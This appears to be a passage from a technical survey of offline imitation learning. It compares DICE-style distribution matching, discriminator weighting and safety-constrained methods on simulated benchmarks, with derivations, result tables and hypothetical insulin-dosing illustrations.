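The bounds depend on quantities that a hospital or robotics laboratory usually doesn't know, such as the rate μ at which disturbances fade and the distance between the expert's rule and the nearest policy in the class. It may be impossible to estimate these from recordings. In the two-system example, even unlimited data with x at zero would not show how either system responds to a drift in x. Engineers can sometimes work this out from physics or by testing the equipment separately, but doctors often have no comparable source for a patient.

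Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. Foster and colleagues found no growth in loss up to 500 steps on Walker2d, even though it has continuous actions and its walking figure can easily fall. Simchowitz and colleagues saw clear compounding within 32 steps, but on a system they had designed to be difficult. Neither result shows where a new task would lie between them.

The theorems also cannot show which of two trained policies is better, because both could satisfy the same bound and behave very differently. Validation error is an uncertain guide. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d test, it tracked performance well under logarithmic loss, but under squared error some policies with similar validation error earned quite different rewards.

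Most of these bounds concern average loss. An average loss of 0.4 over 200 decisions could mean that every run goes slightly worse than the expert's, or that 499 runs out of 500 go perfectly and one incurs the maximum loss of 200. On an intensive care ward, the second policy might kill a patient, but the bound would be the same for both.

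## Simulation experiments with extra recordings of mixed quality

Worst-case theorems do not predict how well a given method will do on a given task, so researchers train policies on fixed recordings and then run them in a simulator, where a fall does no harm. Many recent methods also learn from a second set of recordings, which is larger and cheaper to collect than the expert's and mostly shows poor behaviour. The experiments test how much a policy can gain from this second set.

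### The usual design

Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated tasks. In some tasks, a jointed figure must run or hop. The Hopper figure has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. In other tasks, a robot hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The expert in the running tasks is usually a neural network that learned by trial and error in the simulator.

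Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024) used a typical design in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*. For each running task, the learner received five recordings labelled as expert and 1,000 recordings of random movement. The researchers also hid zero, three or five more unlabelled expert recordings among the random ones. Training used only these recordings. The researchers then ran the trained policy in the simulator and scored it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's average, so a policy can score above 100.

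The proportion of expert runs in the extra recordings varies widely between papers. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) describes a common design with one labelled expert run and a mixed set of 200 expert runs and a million random steps. The learner's main task in that design is to find the 200 expert runs. In the hardest version of Ghosh and colleagues' design, the extra recordings contain no expert runs and show only how the simulated body responds to being moved.

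Lower-quality recordings can still be useful. Kim, Seo and colleagues point out in *DemoDICE* that expert demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible situations and actions, which makes learning from them alone unstable. A random run may include a stumble that the expert never had, and may show which movement recovered from it.

### Matching occupancy distributions

Distribution matching trains a policy to reproduce both the expert's individual choices and occupancy distribution. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods do this from fixed recordings, and DemoDICE is the standard version for data of mixed quality.

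The occupancy distribution of a policy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(situation s and action a at time t)

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the total equal 1. Let d_E be the expert's distribution and d_M the distribution of the mixed recordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. DemoDICE looks for the d that maximises the following objective, which *CEIL* (2023) gives in this form:

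−KL(d‖d_E) − α KL(d‖d_M)

The first term draws the policy towards the expert. The second keeps it close to the recordings, because nothing in the data supports a policy that strays from them. The parameter α sets the strength of this second term.

Many distributions satisfy no policy at all, because a policy can only be in a situation if it started there or arrived from another one. The flow constraint expresses this for every situation s:

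Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s̄, ā) d(s̄, ā)

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting situations, T gives the probability of each next situation, and the last sum runs over all previous pairs (s̄, ā). With the insulin drip, no policy can keep patients at 110 mg/dL half the time unless they reach that level from their previous levels. *OLLIE* (2024) notes that the frequencies in a finite set of expert runs usually violate the constraint. No policy can then match them exactly, and the best available result is the nearest distribution that some policy could produce.

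The solution takes five steps.

1. **Rewrite the objective around the mixed data.** Let r(s, a) = log(d_E/d_M). The objective then equals the average of r under d, minus (1 + α) KL(d‖d_M). The quantity r works like a reward, positive for pairs that are more common in the expert's recordings than in the mixed ones.

2. **Form the Lagrangian.** Give each situation a multiplier ν(s), and add to the objective ν(s) times the right side of the flow constraint minus its left side. Write w = d/d_M for the unknown correction to the recorded frequencies. Collecting terms gives

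   (1 − γ) E_start[ν(s)] + E_mixed[w e − (1 + α) w log w]

   where e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s), and s′ is the next situation. Both averages are now over recorded data, so the calculation needs no runs of the new policy.

3. **Solve for the weights.** Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = exp(e/(1 + α) − 1).

4. **Solve for the multipliers.** Substituting these weights leaves a problem in ν alone, which is to minimise

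   (1 − γ) E_start[ν(s)] + (1 + α) E_mixed[exp(e/(1 + α) − 1)]

   The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, though a neural network usually stands in for ν and removes that guarantee.

5. **Clone with weights.** Train the policy to maximise the average of w(s, a) log π(a | s) over the mixed recordings.

The multiplier ν(s) behaves like an estimate of how good situation s is, judged by how closely behaviour from there can match the expert's. An action therefore gets a high weight if the expert often takes it, or if it leads from a bad situation to a better one. The policy learns only from recorded actions, so the method does not have to guess the value of actions that nobody tried.

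Small changes to this derivation produce the other DICE methods. Replacing r with recorded rewards gives OptiDICE, an offline reinforcement learning method that *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates and extends. Kim (2023) describes LobsDICE, which compares pairs of successive situations and so works when the expert's actions are missing. Two recent papers, *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) and *DualCOIL*, add recordings of behaviour to avoid. Both subtract the divergence from these bad demonstrations and prove that the problem stays convex if the expert term outweighs the bad one. Safety-constrained versions of DICE add a limit on unsafe behaviour to the same calculation.

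### Density ratios and discriminators

The value of r depends on the ratio d_E/d_M, which is easy to compute when pairs repeat. Suppose pair A appears 10 times in 100 expert records and 50 times in 10,000 mixed records. Its frequencies are 0.1 and 0.005, so its ratio is 20 and r is about 3. Pair B appears once in the expert records and 2,000 times in the mixed records. Its frequencies are 0.01 and 0.2, so its ratio is 0.05 and r is about −3.

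If the weights were the ratios, A would count 400 times as much as B. With α = 1 and γν(s′) − ν(s) = 0 for both, DemoDICE's weights are proportional to the square root of the ratio, so A counts 20 times as much. If B is a clumsy step that brings a stumbling figure back upright, γν(s′) − ν(s) might be 4 for B. That would raise e for B from −3 to 1 and multiply its weight by about 7.4, so A would count only 2.7 times as much.

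In most real tasks the measurements are continuous, so no pair repeats exactly. Researchers then train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability c(s, a) that a pair came from the expert set. If both sets have equal weight in training, the best possible classifier gives c = d_E/(d_E + d_M), and c/(1 − c) recovers the ratio. For A, c is 0.952, and for B it is 0.048. Errors in c near 0 or 1 distort the ratio greatly. If the classifier gave A 0.99 instead of 0.952, its ratio would rise from 20 to 99. To prevent this, Ghosh and colleagues limit c to between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the ratio between 1/9 and 9.

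Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use the discriminator's output to weight the examples in behaviour cloning. Their method, DWBC, leaves out the flow constraint and the multipliers. It alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, and each takes the other's output as an input.

An ordinary classifier learns to reject the good runs hidden in mixed data. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this by assuming that some share η of the mixed records is of expert quality. This share is a guess, since the mixed set has no labels. The method estimates the error on the poor records as the error on the whole mixed set, minus η times the error on the known expert records if they were labelled "poor". In Ghosh and colleagues' HalfCheetah test with five hidden expert runs, the correction raised the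 score from 16.7 to 24.7. With no hidden runs, it made almost no difference.

DWBC also weights each pair without regard to what followed it. Ghosh and colleagues' method, ROIDA, clones the pairs with high ratios and uses the rest to learn which actions lead back to situations the expert visited. Yan and colleagues weight each recorded step by the sum of the discriminator scores of the steps after it, so a step that eventually led to expert-like behaviour gets a higher weight.

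Yan and colleagues designed their method for recordings with gaps, which can make DICE fail completely. In step 4 of the derivation, each situation normally enters the average twice, pushing ν up as the start of a recorded step and down as the end of the previous one. If the step that starts in a situation is missing, only the downward push remains, and ν for that situation can fall without limit. When Yan and colleagues deleted 5% to 50% of the steps from the mixed recordings, two DICE methods often collapsed, while theirs stayed largely stable. Hospital records have many gaps of this kind, such as a missed glucose check.

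### Energy-based matching with expert data alone

Jarrett and colleagues try to match the expert's occupancy distribution without any extra recordings. A policy's occupancy distribution is the product of how often it visits each situation, ρ(s), and how it acts there, π(a | s). Matching the expert therefore means minimising

−E_expert[log ρ(s)] − E_expert[log π(a | s)]

The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The first is a problem, because computing ρ(s) would require running the policy.

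Their method replaces ρ(s) with an energy-based model, which gives each situation a score for how common it should be. The policy network already produces a number f(s, a) for each possible action, and π(a | s) is exp f(s, a) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. Suppose the numbers for lowering, keeping and raising an insulin rate are 2, 4 and 1. The policy then keeps the rate with probability 0.84. The numbers 7, 9 and 6 would give the same policy, so behaviour cloning leaves their overall level undetermined. Jarrett and colleagues use this level to model how common a situation is, by making ρ(s) proportional to the sum of the exponentials. The second set of numbers then gives the situation a score about 148 times as high as the first set does.

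Training on both terms teaches the network what the expert's situations look like as well as what the expert does in them. Jarrett and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier offline methods in control and healthcare tasks. But the energy model describes the situations the expert encountered and is not linked to those the learned policy will encounter. The method therefore cannot distinguish Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems, whose expert recordings are identical. Agrawal works in the same strictly batch setting but enforces a consistency condition called the Markov balance equation, using probability densities estimated from the recordings.

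### Learned models with a penalty where data are thin

Mixed recordings can also train a model of the environment, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the action. The policy can then train in this model and learn corrections that never appear in the expert's runs. Park et al. (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, propose a framework of this kind, partly because non-expert recordings can be much cheaper than expert ones.

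To keep the policy from exploiting errors in the model, researchers often train several models separately and subtract a penalty, λ times the models' disagreement, from the policy's score. Five models might predict glucose levels between 108 and 113 mg/dL for a dose that nurses often give, but anything from 40 to 95 for a dose three times as large. The penalty would steer the policy away from the larger dose. This approach is called pessimism because it counts uncertainty against the policy.

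If λ is too small, the policy exploits the model's errors, and if it is too large, the policy stays with the recorded behaviour and improves little on cloning. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error, because models trained on the same records have the same gaps. If the records omit something that affects glucose, such as a meal, all five models may make the same wrong prediction. Jarrett and colleagues advise against estimating a model offline unless the problem is small or discrete.

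A related idea showed no clear benefit in a recent test. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, compared methods on eight simulated tasks. One method used a model trained on mixed recordings to keep a diffusion policy near demonstrated behaviour. It scored lower than the same kind of policy without the model on seven tasks, though most of the differences were within the variation between training runs. The policy did not practise in the model, so the result is only weak evidence about pessimism.

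### What the extra recordings contribute

Ghosh and colleagues' results show that scores depend heavily on how a method uses the extra data. The table gives average scores over their three mixtures, rounded to whole numbers. For the four hand tasks, the learner had 50 labelled expert runs, and the 1,000 extra runs came partly from imitation policies instead of random movement.

| Task | Cloning, expert runs only | Cloning, all runs | DemoDICE | DWBC | ROIDA |
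|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67 | 2 | 53 | 76 | 87 |
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 103 | 1 | 106 | 108 | 109 |
| Ant | 59 | 31 | 49 | 69 | 73 |
| Pen | 74 | 13 | 68 | 97 | 99 |
| Door | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Hammer | 73 | 0 | 7 | 98 | 121 |
| Relocate | 33 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 65 |

Cloning all the recordings worked very badly on most tasks because poor runs vastly outnumbered good ones. DemoDICE did better, but it did worse than cloning the expert runs alone on seven of the eight tasks. The likely cause is the second term of its objective, which pulls the policy towards the mixed recordings even when nearly all of them are bad. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) criticises the term for this and proposes a looser one.

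DWBC beat cloning on every task, but largely by finding the expert runs hidden in the mixed set. When the set contained none, its lead shrank to 0.3 points on HalfCheetah, 0.4 on Door and 2 on Relocate, and it stayed more than five points ahead only on Pen and Hammer. ROIDA gained more from poor data. With no hidden expert runs, it scored 118 on Hammer and 60 on Relocate, while cloning scored 73 and 33.

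A few more labelled expert runs can help as much as a large mixed set. When Ghosh and colleagues gave behaviour cloning seven expert runs instead of five, it scored 80 on Ant and 26 on HalfCheetah. ROIDA scored 77 and 25 with five labelled expert runs and a mixed set of five unlabelled expert runs and 1,000 random ones. On Hopper, ROIDA led clearly, 88 to 79. Small gaps are unreliable, since the paper reports two different scores, 8.7 and 14.5, for cloning the same number of HalfCheetah runs. But if an expert can easily record two more runs, doing so may be a better use of effort than adopting a more complicated algorithm.

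### When plain behaviour cloning wins

Yang and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks, including parking a car, closing a box and inserting a peg. They measured success over 50 attempts for each of five training runs. Behaviour cloning, using only expert data, beat DWBC on five tasks and DemoDICE on four. DemoDICE did much better than cloning at closing the box, succeeding 82.0% of the time compared with 54.8%. Its other three wins were by less than one percentage point.

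Cloning did better than the weighted methods on BlockPush, where a robot arm must push two blocks into two target zones and can do so in more than one order. Cloning succeeded 34.4% of the time, DWBC 26.0% and DemoDICE 3.6%. Weights that favour expert-like behaviour do not help a policy stick to one of several valid strategies.

All three did far worse than a diffusion policy, which succeeded 83.6% of the time with the expert data alone. Yang and colleagues trained the ordinary clone with squared error, which favors the average of two good actions. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, that average can be straight ahead. A diffusion policy can learn both actions and pick one. On this task, the form of the policy mattered much more than the extra recordings. But the diffusion policy succeeded less often than the ordinary clone at hammering (79.2% vs. 96.0%) and at inserting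 the peg (53.6% vs. 66.4%).

The quality of the supposed expert data also changes the ranking. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the clean expert set with records filtered from a mixed one. When 23% of the selected records for a sweeping task came from the real expert, DemoDICE succeeded 66.7% of the time and cloning 53.3%. With a stricter filter that raised the share to 84%, cloning succeeded 94.7% of the time and DemoDICE 80.7%. On the box task, DemoDICE led by 15 points with the loosest filter, but under the strictest filter the two methods were level.

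These results fit Foster and colleagues' theorem, which shows that cloning a consistent expert is about as good as any method can be in general. Cloning is hard to beat when the expert runs are clean and cover the task. A weighted method helps more when expert runs are scarce and more good runs are hidden in the mixed set.

### When the expert recordings are a skewed sample

Distribution matching assumes that the expert recordings show situations in the same proportions as the expert meets them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this assumption fails. For example, a sensor that often breaks down in summer would record too few summer days. Every recorded action would still be the expert's, but a method that matches the recorded frequencies would be matching the wrong ones.

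A skewed sample can also make the classical error bound useless. Seo and colleagues adapt an example in which the clone may choose wrongly in the first situation, and a wrong choice there makes all its later decisions wrong. With a horizon of 200 and a 0.2 chance of that first mistake, the average loss is 40. In proper expert data, the first situation makes up 1/200 of the records, the error rate is 0.001, and the H²ε bound gives exactly 40. If the first situation makes up one record in 10,000, the measured error rate falls to 0.00002 and the bound gives 0.8, although the clone's average loss is still 40.

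Their method, DrilDICE, prepares for the worst plausible proportions. Let C(s) be the clone's disagreement with the expert in situation s. DrilDICE trains the policy to minimise

max over d of { E_d[C(s)] − α D(d‖d_data) }

where D is a measure of divergence and d must satisfy the flow constraint. The derivation runs as before, with C(s) in place of r and α in place of 1 + α. In DemoDICE, high weights go to pairs that are typical of the expert. In DrilDICE, they go to pairs where the clone is wrong or which lead to places where it is wrong. Training alternates between computing these weights and cloning with them.

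The flow constraint prevents the maximisation from putting all the weight on the single situation where the clone does worst when no policy would spend all its time there. If the expert's true distribution is among those the method considers, the error under that distribution can't exceed the worst-case error, so reducing the worst-case error limits it too.

Seo and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four rooms, where the policy must reach a goal. They raised the third room's share of the expert records from 8.9% to 40%. The cloned policy then chose correctly in 26 of that room's 27 squares but did worse in the other rooms. In the worst quarter of its runs it scored 55, compared with 60 for DemoDICE and 80 for DrilDICE. Over all runs, the three averaged 89, 90 and 95, so the average hid most of the difference.

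In Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Seo and colleagues changed how much of the data came from typical situations or actions. DrilDICE had the best average score in 17 of 18 settings. Plain cloning beat DemoDICE in 11 of them. In one Walker2d setting, cloning scored 30, DemoDICE 22 and DrilDICE 78. A robust method without the flow constraint scored 46, which suggests that the constraint accounted for much of DrilDICE's improvement. They ran DemoDICE without extra recordings, so these results concern distribution matching itself and don't show how well it uses mixed data.

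Reweighting cannot make up for data missing from the recordings. In HalfCheetah, cloning scored 73 and DrilDICE 77 when most records came from the beginnings of runs, but they scored 2 and 6 when most came from the ends. The researchers added a record of every square in the grid and complete expert runs in the other tasks so that no important region was entirely absent. DrilDICE also assumes that the experts act consistently and that the environment does not change.

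### What simulator scores cannot show about hospitals or factories

Unlike clinicians, the experts in the running tasks see only what the recordings contain and respond to it consistently. A high score in Hopper, one of these tasks, therefore shows only that a method can recover a rule that exists in the data.

Bad behaviour is also much easier to spot in these experiments. Random movement looks nothing like running, so a discriminator can easily separate the two. A poor insulin dose is harder to detect because it often looks like a good one, and it might have been right for a slightly different patient. Suppose a hospital labels the records of its best unit as expert and adds the records of all its other units. If the best unit treats less severely ill patients, the discriminator can separate the two sets by how ill the patients are. The method would then give high weights to easy cases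 and low weights to the hard ones, where the policy most needs examples. This problem rarely arises in the simulator because good and bad runs usually start from similar positions.

The flow constraint assumes that an action has the same range of effects throughout the data. In a factory, the same command can move a new machine and a worn one differently. If the recordings are not labelled by machine, a DICE method will combine steps that no single machine could make in sequence. Agrawal has developed an offline method meant to handle differences between the recorded environment and the one in use, but factories would still need to know how large a difference to allow for.

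Simulators also make it easy to choose a method's settings. In the Walker2d experiment described above, DrilDICE scored 78 with one measure of divergence and 43 with another. A researcher can discover this difference by running both policies, but a hospital cannot. Validation error may not identify the better policy either, because Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's prediction error and its score. If researchers choose a method's settings by its simulator scores, the published result benefits from online interaction that a hospital would not have.

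A fall lowers the score mainly by reducing running time. A policy that runs fast and sometimes falls can therefore score the same as one that runs slowly and never falls, but a hospital could not treat the two as equal.

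## Simulation experiments on learning to stay within safety limits

A policy that copies good experts accurately also copies the risks they take. Drivers who make good time sometimes run red lights, and skilled nurses sometimes raise an insulin rate when they should have waited. Recordings rarely label the unsafe steps, and an offline learner cannot identify them by trial and error. Researchers have therefore looked for guidance that takes less work to provide, such as marking a whole run as bad, or recording some runs that emphasize caution and others that emphasize speed.

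### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. The aim is to find the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

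where r is the reward, c is the cost, b is the limit and γ is the discount factor. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. For the insulin drip, c could be 1 for every hour that a patient spends below 63 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, b = 0.5 would then allow half an hour per patient.

The E stands for an average over runs, so the limit does not apply to each run separately. If 99 patients spend no time below 63 mg/dL and one spends 50 hours there, the average is half an hour and the policy meets the limit.

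Most experiments use DSRL, a public collection of recordings from simulated tasks in which both the reward r and the cost c are known. In imitation experiments, researchers hide r and c from the learner and use them only to build the datasets and score the finished policy. In the velocity tasks, a jointed figure must move fast but incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, a small robot must circle an area, reach goals or press buttons, and incurs a cost for crossing boundaries or touching hazards.

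### SafeDICE and non-preferred trajectories

A non-preferred trajectory is a run that does the task well but breaks the safety limits. In their SafeMIL work, Burnwal and colleagues note that labelling a whole run is easier than defining a cost for every step, and that recordings of some bad runs, such as vehicle accidents, already exist.

SafeDICE, published in 2023, learns from a small set of non-preferred runs and a large unlabelled set. It treats the unlabelled set as a mixture in which a share α of the behaviour is non-preferred and the rest is safe. Subtracting the non-preferred part gives the safe distribution:

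d_safe = (d_U − α d_N) / (1 − α)

Here d_U is the distribution of the unlabelled set and d_N that of the non-preferred runs. Suppose an action makes up 20% of the steps in non-preferred runs and 12% of those in the unlabelled set. If α is 0.5, the action makes up 4% of safe behaviour. At 0.6 this falls to zero, and at any higher value it is negative, so the result depends heavily on α, a share that nobody has measured. SafeDICE then uses the logarithm of d_safe/d_U in the usual DICE calculation and applies the resulting weights when it trains on the unlabelled steps by behaviour cloning.

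### How SafeMIL learns a cost for each step

SafeMIL estimates a cost ĉ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for every step, although the labels apply only to whole runs. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which each label describes a group of examples, called a bag, rather than a single example. In SafeMIL, each bag holds K runs.

1. Draw K runs from the non-preferred set and K from the unlabelled set.
2. Add up the estimated costs within each run, and average the totals over each bag to get the scores S_N and S_U.
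3. Adjust ĉ to reduce −log[1/(1 + exp(S_U − S_N))], which pushes the non-preferred bag's score above the other one.
4. Clone the unlabelled runs, giving each a weight of exp(−C/β), where C is its estimated total cost and β sets how sharply the weight falls.

Large bags make the comparison in step 3 more reliable. If only 10% of the unlabelled runs are safe, a single run drawn from them will usually be as bad as a non-preferred one. A bag of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one safe run, and a bag of 128 almost certainly contains one. Burnwal and colleagues used bags of 128 short segments, each five or ten steps long. Many segments from a bad run are harmless, but the average over 128 of them should still be higher than that for unlabelled segments.

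The tests only partly supported using large bags. In the Swimmer velocity task, larger bags produced safer policies until the benefit levelled off. In Point-Goal1, a navigation task, bag sizes of one and eight did slightly better than larger ones.

### How blame can reach the wrong step

Training compares only the total costs of runs. Apart from discounting, it therefore pushes up the cost of every step in a non-preferred run equally, and pushes down the cost of every step in an unlabelled run equally. The net push on a type of step depends on how much more common it is in non-preferred runs than in unlabelled ones, whether or not it causes harm.

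Suppose a hospital marks insulin episodes that ended in severe low blood sugar as non-preferred. Each episode has eight decisions, and the average counts in the table are invented.

| Decision | Non-preferred episodes | Unlabelled episodes | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate steady | 6.0 | 7.6 | −1.6 |
| Raise the rate while glucose is falling | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Stop the drip and give sugar | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |

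The careless increase caused the harm, but the sugar is blamed more. A careless increase often does no harm, so it also appears in episodes that went well, whereas nurses give sugar almost only when a patient's glucose is already low.

If training raises ĉ to 1 for both decisions and lowers it to 0 for a steady rate, an uneventful episode keeps its full weight of 1. But if a patient's glucose fell for some other reason and the nurse correctly gave sugar, that episode's weight is 0.14 with β = 0.5, the value in the SafeMIL experiments. The clone would then learn very little from the examples of how to rescue a patient. Larger bags would not help, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same misleading averages.

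This problem is milder in the velocity tasks because the harmful step, breaking the speed limit, is also the one that best distinguishes bad runs from the rest.

### OSIL's substitutes for reward and cost

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, returned to the constrained decision process and replaced both of its missing quantities. For the reward, they assume that all the unlabelled runs performed well, however unsafe some of them were. They then prove a lower bound on the reward of a new policy π:

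J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − [2ε/(1 − γ)] √KL_max

J is the expected total reward, and π_U is the policy that produced the unlabelled runs. ε is the most that one action can change π's expected later reward, compared with π's usual choice. KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any situation. A policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour therefore cannot lose much reward, so behaviour cloning can replace reward maximisation.

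The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a divergence of less than 0.000025 in every situation. OSIL reduces the average divergence over the recorded situations, which is easier to compute but gives no such guarantee. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence may stay high in rarely visited situations, but consider this usually acceptable because the policy is unlikely to reach them. However, covariate shift makes such visits more likely, and OSIL adds to this shift by training its policy to move away from part of the recorded behaviour.

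For the cost, OSIL trains a model to give non-preferred runs higher totals than unlabelled ones, much as SafeMIL does. An additional training term makes steps from the same short segment look similar to the model. A second network, Q_c, estimates the total later cost that follows from an action. The policy is then trained to minimise

−E[log π(a | s)] + α E[Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))]

where s₀ is a starting situation. The first term is behaviour cloning and the second penalises the expected cost of a run. Here α is the strength of the penalty, which rises when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones.

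In the insulin example, looking ahead would correct some of the wrongly assigned costs. Q_c would be high for the careless increase, because the sugar that tends to follow it is assigned a high cost. But giving sugar would still carry that false cost, and the term that makes neighbouring steps look similar could spread it to other harmless decisions made around the same time.

### Results for SafeMIL and OSIL

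Both methods were tested on the same six DSRL tasks with 50 non-preferred runs. SafeMIL also had 200 unlabelled runs, some low-cost and some high-cost, with none in between. The table shows how far each policy's average cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC is a competing method that learns to rank unlabelled runs above non-preferred ones. The last column shows the average cost of SafeMIL's worst 20% of runs, relative to the same reference policy.

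| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest in the velocity tasks, where its reward ranged from 87% to 99% of the reference policy's. Its results in the navigation tasks were mixed, and in Point-Circle2 its excess cost was about eight times that of T-REX-WBC.

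On Point-Button1, SafeMIL's average cost was 10 points below the reference average, but its worst 20% of runs averaged 97 points above it. The other 80% must therefore have averaged about 37 points below it. Judged by its overall average alone, SafeMIL would look safer than the reference despite these high-cost runs. The competing methods had the same problem, with their worst runs 65 to 95 points above the reference.

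OSIL's unlabelled data included runs of intermediate cost, which SafeDICE's two-part mixture leaves out. Burnwal and colleagues found that SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning in most tasks, and suggest this mismatch is why. They report that OSIL's safety across all six tasks was nearly 2.8 times better than the best competitor's. They did not include SafeMIL in the comparison, so these results do not show which of their two methods is safer.

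Another experiment replaced OSIL's learned costs with the true ones to measure how much the learned costs hurt performance. The change made almost no difference in the velocity tasks but improved results in Point-Circle2. In the other two navigation tasks, the policies trained with learned costs were safe but earned less reward, perhaps because the cost model made them too cautious. The model recovered the true total cost of runs well in three tasks and only partly in the other three.

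### Constraint Transformer and limits inferred from treatment records

Hospital records seldom label whole courses of treatment as good or bad. Constraint Transformer, a method designed for such records, assumes that clinicians mostly keep within unwritten limits and infers those limits from their actions. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, so the penalty it assigns to a dose can depend on the patient's earlier measurements and treatments. This history matters because a sudden jump between two doses may be dangerous even if each dose is normal by itself.

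Clinicians' records contain few unsafe decisions to contrast with the safe ones, so the method trains a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to generate unsafe sequences without harming anyone. But these sequences involve treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so the model may predict their effects poorly.

Inferring limits from good behaviour is also ambiguous. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *DexDICE* that many different cost functions can explain the same demonstrations. If nurses in one unit never exceed 10 units of insulin an hour, higher doses might be dangerous, or those patients might never have needed more.

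### DexDICE and two sets of demonstrations

DexDICE avoids estimating a cost. The learner gets a small set of cautious demonstrations, which are safe but may be slow, and a small set of high-performing ones, which may be unsafe. It also gets a large unlabelled set that shows how the environment responds to actions. With d_S for the cautious distribution and d_P for the high-performing one, the aim is to

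minimise KL(d‖d_P) subject to support(d) ⊆ support(d_S)

The policy should imitate the high-performing expert as closely as possible, using only situation-action pairs that the cautious expert also used. The flow constraint from the DICE derivation still applies.

DemoDICE could use the same two sets by penalising divergence from d_S, but it would also imitate how often the cautious expert took each action. Suppose a robot can take a long way round, a short safe route or a dangerous gap. The cautious operator takes the long way 95% of the time and the short route 5%. The fast operator takes the long way 10% of the time, the short route 50% and the gap 40%. Both methods rule out the gap. If the robot makes only this one choice, DexDICE keeps the fast operator's proportions for the two safe routes and takes the short one 83% of the time. DemoDICE takes it 34% of the time with a penalty strength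 of 1, and 77% with the weaker penalty of 0.1 that Seo and colleagues used in their experiments.

To decide which pairs are safe, DexDICE trains a discriminator to tell the cautious set from the unlabelled one. It then sets a threshold that accepts all but the lowest-scoring 1% of the cautious pairs. Pairs above the threshold get extra weight in the final cloning step.

### DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks

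Seo and colleagues tested the method on 38 DSRL tasks, including nine in a driving simulator. The cost limit was 20, 40 or 80 per run, depending on the task. The learner had ten runs that stayed below the limit and ten whose reward exceeded that of 90% of the safe runs. The table combines their results for the three families of tasks. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest, and cost is scaled so that 1 is the limit. TraC, an offline reinforcement learning method, received guessed rewards and costs.

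| Method | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with the best reward among safe methods | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high-performing runs | 5 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.81 |
| DWBC | 7 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.66 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| DemoDICE, kept near the cautious runs | 32 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

DexDICE earned a higher reward than DemoDICE at about the same safety cost, as the example with the routes would suggest. It was not safer, since DemoDICE met the limit in one more task. In the driving simulator, DemoDICE stayed within the limit in all nine tasks and DexDICE in seven. DexDICE's worst result was twice the permitted cost, in a task where a simulated car must drive in circles. These figures are also averages, and the published scores do not include a measure of the worst runs.

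In a separate comparison, SafeDICE exceeded the limit in 20 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the non-preferred runs, which leave some unsafe behaviour unmarked. This result and the earlier ones for SafeDICE come from papers that propose competing methods, so they may understate how well it could perform with careful tuning.

DexDICE's main results used the same 1% threshold in every task, and 31 tasks stayed within the limit. When the researchers instead picked the best threshold for each task after seeing the simulator scores, the number rose to 36.

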